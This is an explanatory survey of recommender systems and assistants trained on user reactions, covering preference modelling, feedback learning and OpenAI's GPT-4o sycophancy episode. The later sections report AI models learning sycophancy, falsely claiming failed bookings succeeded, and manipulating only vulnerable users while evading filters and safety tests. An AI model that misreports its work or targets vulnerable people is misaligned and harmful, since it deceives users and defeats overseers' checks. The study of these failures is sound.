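Each *f*ₖ is a prediction about behaviour or some other signal, and *v* estimates how satisfied the person would be with the item given her request. Suppose the next clip scores 0.9 on behaviour and 0.1 on her wish to wind down, while a quiet audio story scores 0.3 and 0.9. If behaviour has a weight of 1, the story ranks higher only when *w*_control is above 0.75. Companies typically choose these weights by testing versions of the service against each other. If the test counts minutes watched, the chosen weight will probably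 be too low to help her. The formula also ranks only the items it is given, so the app will never suggest stopping unless the developers add that as an option.

A language model can judge whether an item fits a request, but it would be too slow to judge billions of items for every request. Carroll and colleagues therefore had one model score films against simulated requests, then trained two more models on the resulting 220,000 examples to reproduce the scores. One turns the request into a list of numbers and the other does the same for each film. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives *v*. The service can prepare the films' lists in advance, so it runs a language model only once for each new request. In their tests, a request for "movies with a green ogre" returned two Shrek films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*.

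In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, the method increased people's sense of control and their satisfaction with the recommendations, without reducing engagement. But choosing a film is a fairly calm task, and the result may not apply to someone scrolling at one in the morning. The system also accepts standing requests, such as no political content after 8pm. Each request is only one term in the sum used to rank items, so a tempting enough item can still outweigh it. To make the request binding, developers would have to remove the forbidden items before ranking the others.

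Survey answers can be added to the sum in the same way, with a model predicting how users who weren't asked would answer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice, drawing on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. The surveys ask about a particular item, such as whether it was worth the user's time, and five of the seven platforms said they already used such surveys.

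One platform reported that its predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. That may be enough to improve the average feed, but for a single person it's close to a guess. The models that make these predictions also use engagement data, so part of what enters the ranking as a stated preference is inferred from behaviour.

### Learning value from return visits

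Some companies have found that people's short-term behaviour conflicts with their later behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

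Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), propose inferring value from when people come back. They assume that each session makes another visit more likely in two ways. The pull of impulse fades quickly, while the pull of having found something useful fades slowly. The rate of visits at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(*t* − *s*)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(*t* − *s*))]

where μ is the person's background rate and the sum runs over past sessions, each at a time *s*. α₁ and α₂ are the numbers of extra visits that a session prompts through impulse and through usefulness, and the βs measure how fast each effect fades.

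Take β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, with time in days. Suppose an evening of clips has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and an evening of repair videos has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. Each evening prompts half an extra visit on average, but at different times.

| Session | Added visit rate just afterwards | Added visit rate a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 1.70 | 0.07 |
| Repair videos | 0.80 | 0.15 |

With enough varied sessions, researchers can use this difference in timing to estimate how much of each effect a given kind of content has. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the quantities are identifiable if the two effects fade at different rates and the content varies enough. They also assume that what the app shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before, which would not hold for a feed that keeps adjusting to her visits.

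The approach also makes the normative assumption that the slower effect is the one the woman values. Because the model leaves out long-term addiction, it can't distinguish a lasting habit from lasting value. If she opens the app every night because she always has, the system could infer that the clips are good for her. This is a serious gap, given Allcott and colleagues' evidence that social media is habit-forming.

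So far the researchers have tested the method only on synthetic data from their own model. One experiment used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. A company could pool the records of similar people, as the researchers suggest, but then the estimate would describe the group better than it describes any one user.

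### Asking people while they browse

Platforms report that few people use plain-language controls. A simple remedy is a reminder to take a break, which most platforms offer. In *Learning to Take a Break*, Saig and Rosenfeld note that users must set up these reminders by hand, and propose learning when each person should pause. Their goal is to sustain long-term engagement, so the pauses may not come when the user wants to stop.

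Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried using Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, to prompt people to reflect on what they want as they scroll. Users can create preferences such as "See More: scientific fun facts" or "Avoid: video games". When the extension can't determine whether a video fits a preference, it asks the user. If a user watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it suggests a preference to avoid them.

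Compass also changes the feed. When fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it searches for matching videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them. This creates a record of views and likes that agrees with what the user said, so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more such videos. If that doesn't work, Compass inserts videos directly. It also hides videos that match an "Avoid" preference.

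The researchers compared Compass with a simpler version that had the same kinds of preference but no prompts. The simpler version steered YouTube's algorithm once when a user created a preference, and again only if the user pressed a button. Eight people used Compass and seven used the simpler version, for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

| | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
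| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

These differences were statistically significant. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much "Avoid" content they saw, in how purposefully they said they scrolled, or in whether they thought their time was well spent. With only 15 people, the study could easily have missed moderate effects on all three.

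The study also can't separate the effect of reflection from that of automation. Compass ran its background searches 21.5 times per person, compared with 5.9 for the simpler version, and its advantage appeared in the first sessions rather than growing as people refined their preferences. People given the simpler version rarely pressed the button, and one forgot the system existed. Prompts do seem to keep people adjusting their preferences, which is notable because people rarely use other controls.

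People mostly wrote about subjects, though, and seldom about pacing or compulsive use, so the woman in Leeds might get excellent clips about plumbing but still be watching them at half past midnight.

### What it costs to teach an algorithm

Without such a tool, she has to teach the algorithm through her choices. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth doing. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, she has a deliberate side and an impulsive side. Here her deliberate side decides whether to open a recommendation, and her impulsive side determines how long she stays. The algorithm maximises engagement and uses what she opens to update its estimate of what kind of user she is.

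Suppose clips hold her longer but are worth 8 to her, while repair videos are worth 10. If enough of the app's users share her tastes and skip clips, the algorithm will offer repair videos from the start. If most people prefer clips, it will offer her clips until she refuses one. Refusing costs her 8 now and gets her repair videos from the next recommendation onwards. If γ is her discount factor, refusing is the better choice when

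γ × 10 / (1 − γ) > 8 / (1 − γ)

or γ > 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account. In general it must exceed

*r*_b / (*r*_b − *r*_a)

where *r*_b is the worth of the item she prefers on reflection and *r*_a that of the tempting one. Here the threshold is 10 / 2, or 5 recommendations. If clips were worth 9.5, it would be 20. The burden is therefore heaviest when the tempting item is nearly as good, although she then loses less each time by giving in. If her horizon is too short, she opens every clip and the algorithm never learns that she would rather have something else.

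A button that shows disinterest lowers the threshold. Suppose she spends half as long on a repair video as on clips, and pressing the button costs her 0.5. She can then open just under half of the clips she is offered and press the button each time one appears. She gives up less enjoyment while teaching the algorithm, so the threshold falls from 5 to

(10 − (8 × 0.5 − 0.5)) / 2 = 3.25

The easier the button is to press, the lower the threshold, down to about 3. If pressing it took her an effort of 4 or more, the button wouldn't help at all.

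These results assume that she knows what each item is worth to her, that the algorithm has an accurate model of how people like her behave, and that it responds to the button so as to maximise engagement. If a company ignores the button, pressing it only leaves her worse off, and Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that existing controls often have little effect.

The model also helps explain why Tuesday is so hard for her. On Sunday she looks far enough ahead to refuse the clips, but nobody is offering her any. By midnight on Tuesday she may be thinking no further ahead than the next two recommendations. Setting a rule in advance lets her make the decision on Sunday, when she is looking further ahead.

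### When the system changes the person

The conflict might also disappear without anyone deciding how to resolve it. After a few months of articles claiming that some people need only five hours' sleep, the woman could stop caring about her bedtime. Her statements and behaviour would then agree, a survey would find her satisfied, and the app would pass the checks in the previous section because it had changed what she wanted.

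Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of this problem. They start from the usual mathematical description of an agent acting over time, a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ, and the agent's actions can change θ:

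*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

When a person is in cognitive state θ, taking action *a* in state *s* has some probability of leading to state *s*′ and cognitive state θ′. The same action can be good by one of her reward functions and bad by another. If no single way of acting is best by all the reward functions she could come to have, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total for converting him is positive from the third step and reaches −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by the tenth. A recommender does roughly the same if its developers train it to maximise engagement over many visits.

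In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If his assistant pushes him into it, he will hate being a poet. In a third, a clickbait feed gets more engagement today but leaves users disillusioned. Carroll and colleagues used examples like these to test eight possible objectives.

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
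|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays even over a single step |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one; it also makes the poet miserable |
| The people she would have become without the system | It can't help her improve on that course, and may still push the poet |
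| The person at each moment, if she changes only as she would have anyway | In most of the examples, the system may do nothing |
| The person now, for the next step only | It serves clickbait, and can't carry out longer plans |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing her goals may still turn her into someone else |
| Every version she could become, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | With Bob, only inaction qualifies |

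The last objective comes closest to a safe default. It allows a change that every version of the person would welcome, which might include some teaching or therapy. But many people disagree with their past selves, and the objective lets any version of a person veto an action that would leave that version worse off by its own standards. An assistant that followed it strictly could do little for anyone whose tastes might change.

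These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Better data wouldn't solve the problem, because the examples already assume the system has complete knowledge of the person's reward functions and of how its actions change them. Examining the ratings more closely wouldn't solve it either. If the system were encouraging Bob to take up swimming, which he dreads now but would come to love, the ratings could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy case, yet most people would approve.

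A company can at least find out whether its system is changing people. Several platforms already keep a random group of users on a chronological feed for months or years. If they regularly asked these users and everyone else how much they cared about sleep, a growing difference between the two groups would be evidence that the system was influencing people. Someone would still have to judge whether the influence was acceptable.

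### The objection from paternalism

People can object that any rule overriding what someone is doing treats an adult as a child. The woman knows what time it is and how tired she will be, so a company that stops the clips for her own good is substituting its view of a good life for hers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes a related case for personalised models, which would respect people's right to define their own values instead of imposing the majority's.

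One reply is that going by her behaviour isn't neutral either, because the company chose autoplay and the order of the clips, and it earns money while she watches. And if the app stops at eleven because she asked it to, the decision to stop was hers.

That reply doesn't settle which of a person's judgements should take priority. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. The assistant can respect either her earlier decision or her current one. Her resolve may have weakened, or she may have recovered and no longer need the rule.

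The reply seems sufficient for a rule that the person wrote herself and can cancel. It is much weaker when a system infers that she would rather be asleep, since its model of her mistakes could be wrong in any of the ways that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. An assistant that has only inferred her preference has good reason to mention the inference and let her decide.

Even a rule she set herself needs a way out, because she can't foresee every night when she sets it. The app could let her cancel the rule permanently after a day's delay, or override it for one night by typing a reason. A mother waiting for her daughter would readily type one, while someone drifting from clip to clip might not bother. Much like Shirali's button, this uses a small effort to separate a considered choice from an impulsive one. It would sometimes fail, because an insomniac determined to keep watching could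 type a reason too.

European law lets users opt out of behaviour-based ranking but doesn't settle what a platform should do when their behaviour and stated wishes conflict. Under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and, where they offer several versions, to let people switch easily at any time. Neither article requires a company to accept a user's rule such as "no clips after eleven".

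A feed without profiling also has drawbacks. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70% and 20%. The woman in Leeds might get to bed earlier with such a feed, but she would lose the repair videos unless she followed someone who makes them.

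## Training assistants on their users' reactions

An assistant writes its own answers, so its developers can use people's reactions to change the answers themselves by adjusting the model's weights. If they trained the model on the message from the woman in Leeds, who pointed out that her tap had only one handle, the assistant might ask the next person with a dripping tap how many handles it has.

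Developers have good reasons to train assistants on users' reactions. Users react for free, and they judge answers to their own questions, while paid raters judge answers to questions somebody else asked. But users also reward flattery, thank assistants for failed work and often can't check what they were told. Training on their reactions can therefore teach a model to flatter them, and to give them failed work or false answers that they will accept.

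### The signals and who supplies them

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the simplest signal, but it covers the whole answer and gives no reason. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give one. Some products also show two answers side by side and ask which is better. This produces the comparisons that reward models are usually trained on, but people may get annoyed if asked too often.

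Edits are more specific. If the woman asks for an email to a plumber and replaces "Hey" with "Dear Mr Shah", the developers can see what she changed, but not whether she did it because she likes formal emails in general or because she knows Mr Shah.

Follow-up messages contain the most detail. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts complaints into four kinds: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, and asking for clarification. Many complaints apply only to the person who made them. For example, someone may ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan, but others who ask for a pasta recipe may not want that. In the study, a language model judged that 47.9% of the complaints should change the answer for anyone asking the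 same question. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each user message into separate points, because one message can mix a correction with a new request. In real conversations, a language model classed about 19% of the points as something any correct answer needed, 43% as optional refinements, and 38% as no reliable guide to improving the answer. A developer who treats every follow-up as a correction during training would therefore teach the assistant many things its other users never asked for.

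The people who react also differ from those who don't. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* that users often just leave. Follow-up messages come from people who thought the assistant was worth another try, so the logs contain few complaints from those who gave up on it.

### Learning from the next message

A language model can often fix its answer once it has seen the user's complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains the model to answer the way it would have if it had seen the complaint beforehand. The method needs no ratings or reward model.

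In one example, a user asks the model whether water is wet and tells it to answer YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only."

The system first looks up the probability that the model gave each token of its reply. It then adds the user's complaint to the original request, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer, and computes the probability of the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new reply. For each token, the training signal is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

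*A*ᵢ = ln [ P(token *i* | conversation, next message, earlier tokens) / P(token *i* | conversation, earlier tokens) ]

Suppose the probabilities came out like this.

| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

Training raises the probability of tokens with positive values and lowers the probability of tokens with negative values, in proportion to the size of the value. Here the comma gets by far the largest penalty, because the reply should have ended there. The complaint makes little difference to "is", because the mistake has already happened by then. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct "YES".

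The log-ratio, averaged over all the tokens the model might write at a given point, is minus the *KL divergence* between the two sets of probabilities, which measures how far apart they are. This average is zero when the two sets match and negative otherwise, so training that raises it moves the model towards the answers it would give if it had already seen the complaint. Researchers call this *self-distillation* because the model serves as its own teacher.

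How a complaint is labeled matters because a user is much more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a reply that broke the rule than after one that followed it. A model that treated the message only as a clue to what the reply said would therefore make extra words more likely, which is the opposite of what the user wants.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model, the log-ratio for a whole reply equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because assumptions about how users respond are assumptions about the planner.

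### What the method gained

The researchers trained on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat that favours conversations containing feedback. These gave them about 50,000 replies that were followed by another message from the user. They also trained one model on an equally large random selection from WildChat. The table shows scores before and after training for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

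| Test | 4B model, selected conversations | 8B model, selected conversations | 8B model, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
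| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most of the gains are small, and two versions of another model, Olmo 3, improved by less than two points on every test. Still, the random conversations did little harm, which is encouraging given how messy they are. When the next message was unrelated to the reply, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4 after a draft email, the log-ratios stayed close to zero.

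When the researchers trained the 4B model to imitate the logged replies directly, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those replies, which older OpenAI models had written. None of these tests involved asking the people in the conversations whether they would have preferred the new answers, and AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. For a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new preferences.

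That speed is also dangerous, because if someone keeps replying "Why can't you just agree with me?", the same calculation lowers the probability of every word of disagreement. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harm. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that presents the complaint, so that the model interprets the complaint in light of those principles.

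Li and colleagues compared the method with their own, using simulated feedback and different tests. The average score rose from 49.17 to 49.56 for Qwen3-8B and fell from 49.81 to 48.69 for a 14-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Their own method, which scored 55.85 with Qwen3-8B and 53.22 with the Mistral model, trains the model's default behaviour only on points that any correct answer needs, and a separate add-on controls when to apply optional refinements. Li and colleagues have an interest in their own method doing best, so this isn't a neutral replication, but it suggests that the original gains depend on the model and the data.

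### How much users' reactions are worth

Without training a model, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether complaints help it revise an answer. Chang and colleagues recorded where people looked and moved the mouse while reading answers, and used this to predict which answer they preferred. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained very small models every night on attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of.

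| Study | Measure | Without reactions, or before training | With reactions, or after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Real complaints resolved, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Real complaints resolved, smaller model | 26% | 53% |
| Chang and colleagues | Correct predictions of the preferred answer | 55% | 64% |
| Chang and colleagues | Gain in answer quality from training, in points on a 10-point scale | 0.12 | 0.35 (mouse only) |
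| Kongsilp | Shopping score out of 100, day 14 | 13 | 45 |
| Kongsilp | The same score, day 60 | 13 | 15 |
| Kongsilp | Airline customer-service tasks completed, day 30 | 25% | 2% |

The first two rows show that users often notice problems that a model doesn't find by itself. These results need some caution because an automated judge decided whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, and its chance-corrected agreement with a human annotator was only 0.24. The evidence is stronger for answers in which the researchers planted errors. There the judge's agreement with the annotator was 0.81, and feedback explaining the fix raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. Telling the model only that something was wrong raised the rate by 3.4 points.

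They then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, and had a strong language model judge which revision was better. With real complaints, it picked the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It tended to favour stylistic improvements over corrections to content. So a company that uses a model to judge whether user feedback helps may wrongly conclude that it doesn't. The paper's title overstates this somewhat, since the judge recognised many corrections, including 81% of the smaller model's when the errors were planted.

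Chang and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat with pairs of models and used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking. After quality checks, 59 workers remained. People tended to read further and longer in answers they liked, and they had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll through long answers. Gaze helped more with short answers, which people can read without touching the mouse.

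The predictor that used both mouse movements and gaze was the most accurate, but training on its predictions improved answers by 0.19 points, compared with 0.35 for the predictor that used mouse movements without gaze. The researchers suspect that the combined predictor fitted noise in the gaze data. Training on the workers' stated choices improved answers by only 0.11 points, although the training procedure differed slightly because those choices came without a measure of confidence. A language model scored the answers, so these results don't establish that mouse movements are a better guide to what people want than their stated choices.

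The workers had also chosen topics from a list meant to contain things they had heard of but didn't know well, so they could tell which answer they enjoyed reading but probably not always which was correct. Consent is more important with this method because it would let a company learn from people who never knowingly rated anything. The crowdworkers had agreed to the recording, but someone at home may not know that their mouse movements count as feedback.

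### When politeness becomes a lesson

Kongsilp's results show most clearly how learning from reactions can go wrong. His shopping model had 0.6 billion parameters and attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated shop. A separate small model selected attempts for training based on the simulated shopper's reactions, and the shopping model trained on those attempts each night.

When the true outcome decided which attempts to accept, the shopping model's score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. It did much worse when the second version of the reaction-reading model decided. In three of five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one case, the shopping model failed to buy a pair of loafers, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reaction-reading model gave the attempt its top rating. The shopping model then trained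 on that attempt and went on to buy almost nothing.

The third version first checks whether the person has given a clear verdict on the result. It counted polite complaints and give-ups as success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. The improvement is partly because Kongsilp built this version after seeing the earlier failure and put a nearly identical example in its instructions. Four of its five runs scored 53–60 on day 14 but fell to 9–22 by day 60, even though at least 90% of their lessons were real successes. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with about twenty for the model that learned from true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

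In the airline test, customers couldn't see the booking database, so they sincerely thanked the agent for cancelling flights it hadn't cancelled. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted in this experiment were failures. Reading reactions better wouldn't fix this, because the customers didn't know what had happened.

Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer comparison, since every run starts at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used a reaction reader, seven accepted a failure as a lesson on the first night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. These runs used tiny models and simulated users.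 A few bad lessons would presumably not ruin a larger model that learns from thousands a night, but a consistent bias in what people thank it for would be more likely to.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered such a bias in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

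In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

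A reward can lose influence without anyone changing it. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and thumbs a weight of *w*, the flattering answer wins when

0.6 + 0.9*w* > 0.8 + 0.5*w*

or *w* > 0.5. At *w* = 0.4 training favours candour, and at *w* = 0.6 it favours flattery, although the primary reward still prefers the candid answer by the same margin. OpenAI gave no weights in either account, so outsiders can't check how much the thumbs contributed. The company itself called its explanation an early assessment.

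The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones. The good A/B result was therefore weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had related research under way, but its release process didn't include a test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

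OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and let behavioural problems, such as deception or personality issues, block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. In the first account, it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Both accounts came out within days of the rollback, too early to show whether these changes worked. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, which fits the effect of stored profiles described earlier, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

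### Training on users who reward harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined a more extreme version of the problem before the GPT-4o update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated its messages. They trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

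The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In another, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The other two involved advice about a risky action and questions about politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When the booking tool failed, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk people out of the trip. Something similar happened with Kongsilp's airline customers, who also rated work they couldn't inspect, though Kongsilp's models mostly stopped completing tasks instead of learning to lie.

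At first all the simulated users rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the users independent people who gave harmful encouragement low ratings, and made the rest gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them to harm themselves, while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

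Simple arithmetic shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose independent users rate sensible advice 0.7 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while vulnerable users rate the advice 0.2 and the encouragement 0.9.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.690 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.704 |

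Training favours the third policy because it has the highest average. A company watching the average would see it rise by 0.014 and have no reason for alarm.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which might have reassured developers about a model that was still manipulating people. Using language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filters missed. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

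These experiments show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would in a real product. The vulnerable users had descriptions written to suggest gullibility, whereas real people give weaker and less consistent clues. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that their advice scenario was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action then had a good experience. The model was small even for 2024, and a more capable one might be less likely to learn manipulation, or better at detecting fainter clues.

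Li and colleagues found that simulated users gave relevant, specific and usable feedback in 97.0% of tasks, while real users did so in only 50.4%. The gap hardly narrowed when the comparison was limited to the same kinds of task. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how quickly a model can learn from feedback, both for useful behaviour, such as writing shorter emails, and for harmful behaviour, such as exploiting someone's loneliness. The GPT-4o update is evidence that ratings can push a model towards harmful agreement, but OpenAI didn't report that the model singled out vulnerable people.

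### Warning signs and safeguards

One early sign of trouble is that users' ratings rise while other rewards, such as those for accuracy, stay flat or fall. Developers can see this only if they track each reward separately, since the total may keep rising. Another sign is that people who have spent hours talking to the model have concerns about it despite good scores. OpenAI's testers couldn't say exactly what was wrong, but a company can delay a release to find out what is bothering its testers.

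A test for sycophancy should measure something the training didn't reward. Developers can ask the same factual question twice, changing only the user's stated opinion. One user writes that a dripping tap can wait until spring, another that it needs fixing tonight, and both ask how much water it wastes in a month. Developers can then measure sycophancy as the share of pairs in which the estimate shifts towards the user's opinion. The questions have to stay out of training, and developers shouldn't keep adjusting the rewards until the model passes, or the test will gradually become part of the training.

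Such a general test could still miss manipulation aimed at a few people. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing no conversations with them. Developers can instead compare the answers to pairs of requests that differ only in how the user is described, one as confident and the other as lonely and dependent on the chatbot. Some differences are appropriate, since a lonely person may need a gentler answer, but the chatbot should not encourage only one of them to stop taking prescribed medicine.

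Wang, Su and colleagues explain why the feedback is hard to filter. When a complaint conflicts with what a model has learned, the model can't tell whether the user is right. A strict filter would remove bad feedback, but also the corrections that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found most useful, which are the ones a model can't work out on its own. Wang, Su and colleagues therefore use such feedback to train a separate critic instead of the model that writes the answers. The critic comments on a draft before the model revises it. A wrong complaint can still spoil an answer, but it doesn't alter the main model.

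Kongsilp recommends learning from a reaction only when the person could check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. The company can verify a booking by looking in the database and code by running the tests. It can't verify relationship advice in this way, and people may reward flattery there more than anywhere else.

Delayed ratings can help when the result takes time to appear. Suppose 90% of people approve of one set of tap instructions when they read it, but only 60% still do the next day, while another set gets 80% and 75%. Training on the immediate ratings would favour the first set, while training on the later ones would favour the second. The 30-point drop also suggests that the first set is more convincing than useful. Fewer people will answer the next day, and those for whom the instructions failed may be especially keen to, so the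 earlier precautions about who answers surveys apply here too. Even a later rating can mislead if the assistant has changed what the person wants, or if the person still hasn't found out that the advice was wrong, which might take thirty years with advice about a pension.

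## Whether a system that understands people will do what they want

An assistant could predict exactly what the woman in Leeds would ask for, enjoy and regret, but its developers might still have trained it to use those predictions for something else. A video service, for example, might predict that she will regret watching another clip and queue it anyway. Alignment researchers have argued since at least 2007 about how likely this is in far more capable systems. Language models came to understand ordinary wishes so well that some readers thought the older essays had been wrong, so much of the recent argument is about what those essays meant.

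### The burning building

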